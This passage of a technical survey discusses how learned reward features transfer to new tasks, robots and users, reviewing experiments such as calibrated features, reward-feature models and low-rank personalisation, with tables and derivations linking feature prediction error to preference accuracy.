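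Retraining can also do damage that an ordinary test misses. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared retrained networks with frozen networks that had a linear head on image classification. On test images similar to the training images, the retrained networks averaged 85.1% and the frozen ones 82.9%. On images that differed from the training data, the retrained networks averaged 59.3% and the frozen ones 66.2%. The frozen networks did better on eight of these ten test sets, and the two exceptions were designed to resemble the training data closely. For a robot, catching this damage means testing the retrained network on scenes unlike those in the new user's comparisons.

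*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The method pre-trains a network on recorded movements without rewards. For a new task, it first freezes the network and searches for the list of a few hundred numbers that best explains the preference comparisons. This search is a convex problem, like fitting a linear head. The method then retrains the network together with that list, because pre-training used no information about the task and may have left the relevant features hard to find.

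Yang and colleagues also showed that a poor result can come from the fitted reward rather than from φ. They used one pre-trained network to make a simulated two-legged robot run and flip, specifying the task first with the true reward values and then with a reward model fitted to preferences. The robot did substantially worse with the fitted model, whose predictions bunched together in the middle of the range. Since the network was the same in both versions, the fitted reward caused the drop in performance.

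### The calibrated-features experiments

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) combine most of these choices in their simulations. They use the term "calibrated features" for features reshaped to suit the context, as in the earlier example of the hot and cold stove.

The experiments use three settings in which a robot arm works at a table with a stove. The arm carries a block of varying weight in the first, a cup of varying fullness in the second, and a utensil of varying sharpness in the third. The stove's heat varies in all three. Each setting has three features. For the cup, these are its tilt and its distances from the stove and a laptop. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features after adjustment for the context, so a full cup has to stay further from the laptop than an empty one.

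Simulated users trained the calibrated features by answering questions about one feature at a time, such as which of two situations better respects the distance from the stove. The baselines learned from ordinary preference comparisons. Three multi-task baselines trained a shared network on 10, 25 or 50 rewards at once, and a fourth used a single reward with equal weights. Every method got 100 training questions when the context affected one feature and 300 when it affected all three.

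The researchers then fitted heads for 10 held-out rewards and scored each on 1,000 pairs of unseen situations, leaving out near-ties. They repeated everything six times with different splits of the data. For each setting, the table gives the results when the context affects all the features and the results for the single-feature case with the largest gap.

| Setting | Features affected by context | Calibrated, M = 5 | Best multi-task baseline, M = 5 | Calibrated, M = 10 | Best multi-task baseline, M = 10 |
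|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stove distance | 80.2% | 65.3% | 84.1% | 69.8% |
| Block | All three | 80.8% | 74.2% | 84.8% | 77.3% |
| Cup | Tilt | 76.3% | 66.0% | 83.5% | 68.8% |
| Cup | All three | 80.7% | 71.4% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Utensil | Distance from person | 82.7% | 69.1% | 85.3% | 76.2% |
| Utensil | All three | 79.3% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 77.5% |

Calibrated features did better in all 12 cases tested, by 3.9 to 14.9 percentage points. The paper's "up to 15%" refers to the largest gap, where the share of wrong predictions fell from 34.7% to 19.8%.

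Training on more rewards did not reliably help the baselines. With 100 questions, the version with 50 rewards had only two comparisons per reward. The versions with 1 and 10 rewards were usually the strongest. With 300 questions, the version with 25 rewards became competitive.

Calibrated features with 5 comparisons beat the best multi-task baseline with 10 in every case, so they need at most half as many comparisons. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues report a tenfold reduction, but that figure leaves out the training questions. Suppose both methods use 100 training questions, and each new reward then takes 5 comparisons instead of 50. Learning one reward takes 105 questions instead of 150, while learning 20 rewards takes 200 instead of 1,100. The method is therefore mainly useful when many tasks or users share the representation.

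Part of the method's advantage comes from starting with the three correct features, so it has to learn only how context changes them. When context affected a single feature, the researchers also assumed that users could say which one, so all 100 questions went to that feature. The advantage was smaller when all three features varied and the questions had to be divided among them. The true rewards were also linear in the calibrated features, which exactly matches the method's linear head. To compensate, the researchers tried both linear heads and small neural networks for the baselines and used the better one, a network with 32 hidden units.

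The simulated users were also very consistent. When two situations differed in reward by 0.1, on a scale where one feature can contribute up to 1, they answered correctly 88% of the time, and at a difference of 0.2 this rose to 98%. Less consistent people would need more comparisons. The published error bars reflect variation across the six splits of the data but not between rewards, so they don't show how much the gaps would change with another ten test rewards.

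Calibrated features were consistently more accurate when frozen than when retrained, especially with few comparisons. Freezing the multi-task baselines made little difference at 5 to 10 comparisons and sometimes helped slightly, but with more data the retrained versions were more accurate. This suggests that the baselines' representations lacked something useful that the networks could learn later. The main published curves show calibrated features frozen and the baselines retrained, so at large M some of the baselines' accuracy comes from learning during the test.

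### Transfer to other robots and scenes

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) test whether a reward representation learned from images still works on another robot. They trained a network on rankings of videos in which a Franka robot arm pushes objects to a goal. The simulated user wanted the arm to push the objects together rather than one at a time. Their method rewards the robot for matching an expert video, with similarity measured in the learned representation, so there is no head to fit.

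The researchers froze the network and used it to reward a different arm, a Kuka. The rank correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.59 on the Franka and 0.47 on the Kuka. A network that predicted the reward directly, trained on the same number of rankings, reached 0.38 and 0.31. Four representations from general image or video training scored between −0.14 and 0.12 on the Kuka. But the user's preference was the same for both arms, so this experiment tests transfer to a new body and provides little evidence about transfer to new rewards.

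*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the extended version, reports how the amount of training data for φ affects the result. Robots trained with the learned reward succeeded about 45% of the time when φ was trained on 25 rankings, 58% with 50, 65% with 100 and 70% with 150. A TPA curve instead holds φ fixed and varies the amount of data for the head. Both curves are worth reporting because a method can need little data for one part and a lot for the other.

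Since then, researchers have built reward models that need no examples from the new task, which corresponds to M = 0. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents one trained on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot. The model takes a video and a written instruction and estimates how far the task has progressed. On recordings from six new scenes and other benchmarks, its rank correlations were on average 14% better than those of earlier models, and it was 32% better, in relative terms, at distinguishing successful attempts from poor ones. The researchers also paired every video from a set of unseen tasks with every instruction. The reward should be high only when the two match, so this test exposes a model that rewards any competent-looking movement.

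Someone choosing a model for a particular robot needs the result for that robot, because an average over many robots can hide large differences. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models that rate a robot's progress from video on a scale of 1 to 5. The paper's own model had the lowest average error, 0.665, but its error on recordings of one two-armed robot was 1.394, more than twice as high. On another dataset it ranked eighth with an error of 0.890, while the best model had 0.495.

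### Missing features and tasks that nobody sampled

A TPA score doesn't identify which feature is missing, and, as with FPE, averaging can hide the gap. Suppose nine of ten test rewards don't involve the laptop and the tenth depends only on it. A representation that lacks the laptop feature but is otherwise perfect scores 100% on the first nine and 50% on the last, an average of 95%. Another representation might capture every feature slightly inaccurately and score 95% on all ten.

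Reporting the accuracy for each test reward would reveal this difference, especially if some test rewards depend on a single feature. Such rewards are rare in a random draw. The calibrated-features experiments had only one among their ten, and it produced many near-ties, which left fewer pairs for scoring. Even a score of 50% on a laptop-only reward wouldn't show whether φ lacks the laptop feature or contains it in a form that the head can't use.

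*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a framework that detects which features the training demonstrations leave underspecified. People may under-emphasise a feature because it is physically difficult to show or because they have too much else to think about. The training situations may also not cover it. Once the framework has identified these features, a designer knows what to ask the user about next, whereas a low TPA shows only that something is wrong.

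A small set of test rewards can also miss failures by chance. If a representation fails on one task in ten, ten randomly drawn test rewards have a 35% chance of including none of the failures. With 20 rewards, the chance is still 12%. These figures assume that future tasks come from the same distribution as the test rewards. If an owner wants the robot to be quiet at night, no weighting of height, tilt and distances will test for that.

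The sampled behaviours limit the test in a similar way. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, point out that ordinary recordings contain few cases in which a robot moves without achieving anything, puts an object in the wrong place or undoes a step it had completed. They therefore selected contrasting cases from 1,117 videos of real robots and tested 27 reward models on them. The best models ranked whole attempts well enough to select the good ones, but their moment-to-moment scores followed how far the recording had run more closely than the state of the task. A test on successful demonstrations would not reveal this, because later moments in those recordings are closer to the goal.

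## Testing whether the representation works for new users

A company might train φ on the choices of 60 households and then sell the robot to thousands of others. To predict how well the robot will serve these new households, the company has to test φ on people whose choices were not used to train it.

### New answers and new people

Within-user generalisation is accuracy on new comparisons from people whose earlier answers helped to train φ. Across-user generalisation is accuracy on comparisons from new people, after the system has fitted their weights to a few answers. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, measure both, which takes four sets of comparisons:

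- training comparisons from known users, to learn φ and their weights
- further comparisons from known users, to measure within-user accuracy
- a few comparisons from new users, to fit their weights
- further comparisons from new users, to measure across-user accuracy

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the prompts in the final test out of training, so both the people and the prompts are new.

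Accuracy can differ a lot between known and new users, so a test on known users alone can make two methods look equally good when they aren't. Bose and colleagues tested several methods on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated language models. PAL, which scores a response by its distance from a user's ideal point, predicted 70.8% of known users' choices, and LoRe, their own method, predicted 71.0%. On new users, LoRe stayed at 71.0%, but PAL fell to 59.0%, below the 61.0% achieved by a single reward shared by all users.

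The gap arises because training fits φ and the known users' weights together, so φ can adapt to those users' peculiarities. In the extreme case, φ has one output per rater, equal to that rater's complete reward, and each rater's weights select the right output. Within-user accuracy could then be excellent even though φ would contain nothing that the raters have in common.

Some published tests measure only within-user accuracy. The original evaluation of variational preference learning (VPL), a method from 2024, used four simulated raters on one popular dataset. Each rater judged responses by a single criterion, which was helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The same four raters appeared in training and in the test, so the model only had to identify which of them was answering. Barreto and colleagues repeated this test as closely as they could and got 61.6% with their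 own method and 61.5% with VPL, but these figures don't show how accurate either method would be for new raters.

### Leaving one user out

Setting aside half the participants is expensive when there are only a dozen. Leave-one-user-out testing lets each person serve once as the new user:

1. Remove all of one user's comparisons from the data.
2. Train φ from scratch on the remaining users. Use only their data to choose settings such as the number of features.
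3. Freeze φ.
4. Fit a new w to M of the removed user's comparisons.
5. Measure accuracy on the rest of that user's comparisons. Also measure the accuracy of a single shared reward trained on the same remaining users.
6. Repeat for every user, and report the individual scores as well as their average.

Removing one user at a time would take 1,000 training runs for 1,000 users, so researchers usually remove larger groups. Close relatives of a removed user should also be removed, because if two members of one household have nearly the same preferences, leaving out only one makes the test too easy.

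The shared reward in step 5 is necessary because personalisation helps more when people disagree more. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a shared reward can predict at most 51% of their choices, while a personal one could predict all of them. If 95% agree, a shared reward can already predict 95% of their choices.

### Reward-feature models

Barreto and colleagues call their version of the two-stage scheme a reward-feature model (RFM). Each training example consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, a rater's choice, and an anonymous rater ID. Ordinary preference data is suitable if it includes these IDs.

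To build φ, the researchers replaced the last layer of a language model with d outputs, one per feature. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that user h prefers y to y′:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−w_h · [φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)]))

Training adjusts φ and the weights to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Every rater's answers affect φ, but only rater h's answers affect w_h.

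For a new user, the system fits only w. In each of the user's comparisons, it subtracts the features of one response from those of the other, which leaves d numbers. Logistic regression then finds the weights that best predict the choices from these differences. In the earlier robot example, path A was 0.6 lower than path B and 0.6 further from the laptop. The difference is (−0.6, 0.6), so an owner who chooses A probably has a higher weight on distance than on height, but one choice isn't enough to tell how large either weight is.

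With fewer comparisons than features, the regression can usually make the weights ever larger, so Shenfeld and colleagues penalise their squares.

### Why more answers cannot replace more raters

Barreto and colleagues also derived a bound on how far performance in the training data can differ from performance in the whole population. Suppose m randomly chosen raters each answer n questions. Let L_S be a predictor's average loss on those answers and L_D its expected loss on a random person from the population, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For any one fixed predictor, with probability at least 1 − δ,

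|L_D − L_S| ≤ (1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm · (V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, averaged over people. V_between is how much the average loss varies from person to person. The number of answers n divides only V_within, so asking the same raters more questions gives a better estimate of how well the predictor works for them, but not of how typical they are.

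The table applies the formula with invented values of 0.04 for V_within, 0.01 for V_between and 0.05 for δ.

| Raters | Answers per rater | Total answers | Largest likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.148 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

With 20 raters, collecting unlimited answers from each barely improves on collecting 50 from each. Spreading the same 1,000 answers over 100 raters cuts the gap by more than two thirds.

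In practice, training selects the predictor that does best on the training data, which makes L_S too optimistic. A second bound corrects for this by adding a term for the number of meaningfully different predictors the model could learn. Personalised models can learn more of these than a shared model, so they may need more data. If everybody has the same preferences, personalisation brings no benefit to offset this.

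One answer from each rater, which the first bound favors if taken literally, can be too few to learn what users share. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves this for a setting where each item is a point in d dimensions and each user prefers items closer to a personal ideal point. All users share the same unknown distance measure. If each user makes at most d comparisons between items in general position, even infinitely many users reveal nothing about that measure, because for any candidate measure, some set of ideal points explains all the answers.

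This holds even if users say exactly how much they prefer one item to another. Take items at positions 2 and 4 on a line, and let the strength of a preference be the difference between the items' squared distances from the user's ideal. A user whose ideal is 2 prefers the first item by 4 − 0 = 4. If the shared measure doubles all squared distances, a user whose ideal is 2.5 also prefers it by 2 × (2.25 − 0.25) = 4, so one answer per user isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

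Reward features have a similar problem. If φ has 32 outputs and each rater gives at most 32 answers, a rater's 32 free weights can fit those answers perfectly for almost any φ. The answers then constrain φ only if the method penalises large weights or assumes something about how weights vary between people. It therefore makes sense to recruit as many raters as possible but ask each one more questions than φ has outputs. Wang and colleagues found an exception when items fall into groups and the items within each group vary in only a few dimensions. A few comparisons per user within each group can then be enough, because the method learns the distance measure for each group separately and combines the results.

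### Tests with constructed users

Barreto and colleagues tested their model using the 13 constructed text features and 8,192 possible users described earlier. In the standard setup, they drew 60 raters, each of whom liked any given feature with probability 0.7. Each rater labelled about 3,200 comparisons during training. The researchers then drew 500 held-out users from the same distribution and tested the model on these users with prompts that were not in the training data. The RFM learned 32 features without access to the 13 constructed ones.

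| Adaptation examples | Accuracy for held-out users |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five or fewer answers from a user, personalised predictions were less accurate than those of a shared reward, which scored 62.6%. A real system could avoid this by starting from the population's average weights and adjusting them as answers come in. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 types of people, so they can't identify a user exactly, but they still raised accuracy by eight points over the shared reward.

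The researchers also fitted personal weights on features from a network trained without rater numbers. With ten examples, accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as with no personalisation, probably because such a network learns only an average reward. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, their preferences cancel out, so training does not favour keeping length in the network's last layer. However, this version had 1,024 weights to fit for each user, while the RFM had 32, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy. A control with the same number of features would show whether it does.

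Another alternative froze the language model and trained a small network on top of it along with the users' weights. It scored between 52% and 56% with ten examples and no more than 57% with 100.

With 32 or more learned features, accuracy hardly fell as the population became more divided. More features also allow finer distinctions between people, but they require more answers from each new user. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six features when each user gave 40 answers. The singular values of the table of users' answers also levelled off at about the sixth. Developers can compute these values before training to get a first estimate of how many features to learn.

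Accuracy for new users also rose as the number of raters grew from 20 to 100. This agrees with the bound, but the runs with 100 raters also used about five times as many labels, because the researchers lengthened training to keep the number of comparisons per rater roughly constant. To isolate the effect of the number of raters, an experiment would have to keep the total number of labels fixed.

The held-out users were also only partly new. Every constructed rater either likes or dislikes each of the 13 features, so a new user only combines familiar tastes in a new way. Unless the researchers removed duplicates, about one held-out user in 20 would by chance have exactly the same preferences as one of the 60 raters.

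### Chat models as a comparison

Barreto and colleagues also gave two chat models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten of a user's comparisons in the prompt and asked them to predict the user's next choice. Neither did better than chance. The researchers suspected that the examples had no effect and that the models applied a general standard of answer quality, which has little to do with a preference for adverbs. A follow-up test supported this. For a user who cared only about helpfulness, Gemini scored 63.4% without any examples and 62.0% with ten.

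Both models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones, so these results don't establish a limit on what chat models can do. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model specifically to summarize a person's preferences from their past choices. Another model then uses the summary to serve that person. The method averaged 75.1% over nine benchmarks, 4.2 points more than GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open model. These benchmarks include recommending products and choosing between responses, so the figure isn't comparable with the RFM's 70.5%.

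Written summaries have the advantage of working with different models, whereas a weight vector is meaningless without the φ used to fit it.

### Reward models in place of people

Constructed users make the test artificial because the experimenter decides what they care about, so Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as the users instead. They used eight public reward models on one dataset and ten on another, PersonalLLM. In each round, they trained φ on the choices of all but one reward model, then fitted new weights to 50 choices from the remaining one. Reward models often agree, so the researchers kept only comparisons on which at least three models disagreed with the majority.

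In most cases the RFM matched or clearly beat both the shared reward and the features learned without rater numbers. Each reward model reflects the average opinion of many people, which smooths out individual differences, so Barreto and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage with individuals. However, the eight reward models include three pairs from the same developers, so a model closely related to the one left out may have remained in training. Leaving out both members of a pair would be a stricter test.

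Bose and colleagues used the same ten PersonalLLM reward models to simulate 1,000 known and 1,000 new users, each with a random mixture of the ten. In their "very diverse" setting, almost every user follows just one reward model. About 100 known users therefore follow each reward model, and a new user is nearly a copy of some of them. LoRe scored 94.3% on known users and 93.3% on new ones, which is good evidence that nine comparisons are enough to recognise a familiar taste. By leaving out a whole reward model, Barreto and colleagues tested whether φ can represent an unfamiliar taste.

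### Low-rank reward models and later re-tests

LoRe stands for low-rank reward modeling, where "low-rank" describes a hypothetical table of all the rewards, with a row for each user and a column for each possible response. If every reward is a weighted sum of the same B features, the table has rank at most B, however many users there are. LoRe is thus very similar to an RFM, except that each user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

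*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called VRF and re-tests LoRe and several other methods on the same three datasets. The table shows accuracy for new users. The Reddit data comes from workers who compared summaries of posts, and the results are for the larger of two training sets.

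| Dataset | Shared reward (Bose and colleagues) | LoRe (Bose and colleagues) | Shared reward (Lee and colleagues) | LoRe (Lee and colleagues) | VRF (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse | 86.4% | 93.3% | 90.5% | 88.6% | 95.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 64.3% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 62.4% |
| PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% | 60.2% | 59.7% | 61.6% |

LoRe's ten-point advantage on PRISM disappeared in the re-test. One possible reason is the underlying network. Bose and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of a frozen reward model that had already learned from many preferences, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a much smaller language model. The comparison shows that LoRe's advantage depends on the setup, but not which difference mattered. A claim that a method transfers to new people is more convincing if it holds for several underlying networks.

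The re-test also included PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. In the most diverse PersonalLLM setting, it scored 94.4% on known users but 81.1% on new ones, nine points below the shared reward. PReF works best when many people judge the same pairs of responses, which is rare in existing datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore added about 50 simulated judgements per prompt to PRISM, so their PRISM results are not directly comparable with the others.

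VRF is designed for users who have given few answers. It represents each user as a probability distribution instead of a single point, which is wider when the user's answers are few or inconsistent. It then sets the weights by comparing this distribution with taste profiles learned from the whole population. On PRISM, its lead over the best competitor was largest, at 1.9 points, when each new user had given only one comparison. In the main PRISM test, its lead over the shared reward was also small, at 1.4 points.

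Methods can be compared by the number of adaptation examples they need only if their questions are chosen in the same way. PReF selects the pairs that would reveal most about a user's weights, and it did as well with 15 of these questions as with more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, using features learned entirely from simulated users. After each volunteer gave 15 answers, the system tailored responses to that person. Volunteers preferred these to GPT-4o's standard responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%), so features learned from simulated people can be useful for real ones. But the volunteers might have liked some of the changes even if they had been tailored to someone else. Showing each volunteer responses tailored to another person would reveal how much of the improvement came from personalization.

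### Minority preferences

Suppose one owner in 100 has a cat and wants the robot's arm to stay away from it. If the company recruits 60 raters at random, the chance that none of them has a cat is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. With 300 raters it is 5%. If no rater has a cat, φ may not include the arm's distance from a cat, and a new owner's answers can't add that feature to a frozen φ.

People who want the opposite of what the raters want are easier to serve if the weights can be negative. If all the raters want the mug low, φ may still contain height, and a new owner who wants it high needs only a weight of the opposite sign. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so it can serve this owner only if one of its shared rewards already increases with height.

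A minority can also be present in the training data but very small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, studied this case with two simulated groups, knowing which group each member belonged to. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains a language model to serve whichever group is worst off. SharedRep-RLHF has the same goal, but its reward models share a layer of features, so the minority's model can also learn from the majority's answers.

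In one experiment, the majority wanted short film reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were both short and positive. In the other, both groups wanted correct solutions to maths problems, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted detailed reasoning. The table shows how well the resulting language models satisfied the minority. For comparison, models trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 in the first experiment and 0.415 in the second.

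| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On the maths problems, separate models did better once the minority made up at least 15% of the data, perhaps because the minority then had enough answers of its own and gained little from the answers of people with different tastes.

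Mukherjee and colleagues also give an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, regardless of the group's size. Such a bound is plausible for the shared features but not for a group's weights, which only its own answers can determine. Both groups took part in training, so the experiments don't test a group that was absent from it.

An average over users can hide such groups, just as an average over test rewards can hide a missing feature. The average also depends on how users are weighted. Lee and colleagues pool all the test comparisons, so a person who contributed 40 comparisons counts ten times as much as one who contributed four. Bose and colleagues average within each person first, which gives everyone equal weight.

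Reporting the lowest individual scores helps, but some will be low by chance. Barreto and colleagues tested each held-out user on about 100 comparisons. Even if the true accuracy were 77% for all 500 users, the lowest measured score would be around 64%. Testing the lowest-scoring users again on new comparisons shows which of them the model predicts poorly. If accuracy for a user stays low even after the system has fitted their weights to many more answers, φ may lack a feature they care about, or they may answer inconsistently.

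## How feature recovery and transfer are related

If a representation contains the features people care about, new rewards should be easy to learn on top of it. For linear rewards and linear heads, a short calculation shows that a low feature prediction error (FPE) guarantees a small error on every new reward, given enough data to fit the head. Good results on new rewards guarantee a low FPE only if the test rewards cover all the features.

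### From feature error to reward error

Suppose there are k true features, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Let f be the list of their values for one behaviour and f̂ the linear probe's predictions of them from φ(x). The probe leaves a residual e = f − f̂. The covariance matrix of e, written Σ, has each feature's mean squared error on its diagonal. The other entries show how much the errors in two features go together. FPE is the average of the diagonal, or in terms of the trace (the sum of the diagonal):

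FPE = tr(Σ)/k

Now take a new reward w·f, with weights scaled so that |w| = 1. The best linear head applies the same weights to the probe's predictions, because the least-squares prediction of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the least-squares predictions. The error that remains is w·e, and its mean square is

wᵀΣw ≤ k·FPE

The inequality holds because the error in one combination of features can't exceed the total error, tr(Σ). The two sides are equal when all the error lies in a single combination and the reward depends only on that combination. For example, a representation that captures three of four features perfectly but omits the laptop feature has an FPE of 0.25. If the reward depends only on the laptop feature, the error is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which is no better than predicting a constant.

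If the features are also independent and normally distributed, the true reward has a variance of 1 and its correlation ρ with the learned reward is √(1 − wᵀΣw). The earlier formula for accuracy, 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, then gives these values:

| Mean squared error of the reward | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 96.8% |
| 0.05 | 92.8% |
| 0.1 | 89.8% |
| 0.25 | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 75.0% |
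| 1 | 50.0% |

Losing even 1% of the reward's variance lowers accuracy by more than three percentage points. To guarantee 90% accuracy on every possible reward over four such features, a representation needs an FPE of about 0.024 or less, so the probe has to explain nearly 98% of the variance.

### From reward error back to features

An experimenter usually averages over many test rewards. Let M be the average of the matrix wwᵀ over those rewards (in this section M is a matrix, not a number of comparisons). It records how heavily the test rewards weight each feature and which features they weight together. The average reward error is

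tr(ΣM)

If the weights are equally likely to point in any direction, M = I/k and the average error equals FPE. Testing many such random linear rewards with plenty of data then measures FPE indirectly.

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) derive a formula of the same form for comparing two networks. They fit the best linear predictor on each network for the same task and measure how well the two sets of predictions align. The average alignment over tasks is a trace that includes a matrix describing the tasks, just as M describes the test rewards. Several popular similarity scores, including one based on canonical correlations, amount to setting that matrix to the identity. Anyone using such a score therefore assumes that the tasks are uncorrelated and equally important, which may not be true of what people want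 from a robot.

Harvey and colleagues also compute the best and worst cases over tasks, which are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a related matrix. For reward learning, the worst case is the largest eigenvalue of Σ. It is worth reporting next to FPE, and a developer can compute it from the probe's residuals without fitting any heads.

To reason from rewards back to features, let λmin(M) be the smallest eigenvalue of M, which is the average squared weight that the test rewards put on the combination of features they cover least. Since tr(ΣM) is at least λmin(M)·tr(Σ),

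FPE ≤ average reward error / (k·λmin(M))

Suppose again that φ lacks only the laptop feature, and that each test reward depends on a single feature. If a quarter of the test rewards depend on the laptop, the average error is 0.25, the same as the FPE. If only 1% do, the average error is 0.01, which looks excellent, but the FPE is still 0.25. The bound still holds, because k·λmin(M) is now 0.04 and 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. If no test reward depends on the laptop, λmin(M) is zero and the average error no longer bounds the FPE.

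A representation can predict every test reward perfectly without recovering each feature, even if every feature appears in those rewards. Suppose two features, height and distance from the laptop, are independent, and every test reward gives them equal weight. A representation that contains only their sum predicts all these rewards perfectly, although its FPE is 0.5. If an owner wants the mug low and far from the laptop, and cares equally about both, the owner's reward depends on the difference between the features. For this owner, any head on that representation does no better than guessing.

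### Two embeddings with the same average scores

Even when the test rewards cover everything evenly, two representations with the same average error can differ greatly. Suppose the same two features are independent and normally distributed. Embedding A contains the height exactly and nothing about the laptop. Embedding B contains both features, each with enough noise that a probe explains half of that feature's variance. A's errors are 0 and 1, and B's are 0.5 and 0.5, so both have an FPE of 0.5.

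| Weight on height | Weight on laptop distance | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.87 | 0.5 | 83% | 75% |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 67% | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 75% |

If the weights are spread evenly over all directions, A also averages 75%. The two embeddings therefore have the same FPE and the same average test preference accuracy (TPA), but A is better for an owner who cares only about height, and B is better for one who cares only about the laptop.

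The exact tie in average accuracy occurs only with two features. With four, an embedding that lacks one feature completely and another that explains 75% of the variance in each both have an FPE of 0.25, but over evenly spread rewards the first averages 85.1% accuracy and the second 83.3%. Ranking by average accuracy would favour the embedding that has no information about the laptop. This happens because accuracy is not a linear function of the error, as the earlier table shows, so two sets of rewards with the same average error can have different average accuracies.

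Chance can also break the tie in the two-feature example. A's accuracy has a standard deviation of about 14 points across rewards, so its average over 20 random test rewards could easily be 72% or 78%.

### How much data shared features save

The algebra so far takes φ as given. Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, work out how much data a system needs to learn φ from some tasks and then use it for another. In their model, each input consists of d random numbers, and only r linear combinations of them matter. Those combinations are the features, and each task weights them differently. The labels are numerical scores with some noise. If the system has n₁ examples in total from the training tasks and n₂ from the new task, the squared prediction error on the new task is at most of order

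dr²/n₁ + r/n₂

up to logarithmic factors. A system that ignored the training tasks would have to fit d weights instead of r, and its error would be of order d/n₂.

The first term is the error from learning the features imperfectly, and the second is the error from fitting r weights to n₂ examples. The first comes from a more general result, in which the error is of order δ² + r/n₂, where δ is the distance between the true and learned subspaces, defined earlier. When the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, as in this model, δ² equals the largest eigenvalue of Σ. So the bound contains the same worst-case reward error as the derivation above, plus a term for having little data about the new task.

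The terms can be roughly estimated for the simulated robot arm in *SIRL*, which has d = 2,037 raw numbers per path and r = 4 features. With 50 examples from a new task, d/n₂ is about 41. Predicting the average every time gives an error of only about 1, so learning from scratch would not work. With known features, r/n₂ is 0.08. Reducing the first term to 0.08 would take about 400,000 training examples.

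These figures leave out constants, so they show only how the terms scale. They also treat the 2,037 numbers as independent, although the position of a robot's elbow hardly changes from one moment to the next. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) includes versions of the bound that replace d with a smaller quantity if the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional subspace.

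The first term does not shrink as the new user answers more questions, so the learning curve of a frozen representation levels off. This also explains negative transfer, where using features from other tasks gives a worse result than learning from scratch. If δ² is 0.08 and the new task has 100,000 examples, a system that learns from scratch has an error of about 0.02, while one that keeps the imperfect features stays near 0.08.

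### Why the training tasks have to differ

The bound above assumes that the training tasks are diverse. Let ν be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of ααᵀ over the training tasks, where α is a task's vector of weights on the r features. ν is calculated the same way as λmin(M), but from the training tasks instead of the test rewards. If ν is zero, some combination of features has no effect on any training label, and no method can learn it from those labels, however many there are.

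When the tasks are spread evenly and |α| = 1, ν is 1/r, its largest possible value. The guarantee for the paper's main estimator requires data in proportion to 1/ν², so with four features, a drop in ν from its maximum of 0.25 to 0.01 multiplies the required number of training examples by 625. A better estimator might need less, but Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan prove that in the hardest cases no method can bring δ² below the order of 1/(νn₁), so some dependence on ν is unavoidable.

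A random split of tasks is a poor check on whether a system has learned rare features. Suppose only one task in 100 involves the laptop, and an experimenter draws the training and test tasks from the same pool. The system then has little data about the laptop, and failing to learn about it hardly raises the average test error. Adding test rewards that depend on each feature separately raises λmin(M) and is easy to do in a simulation.

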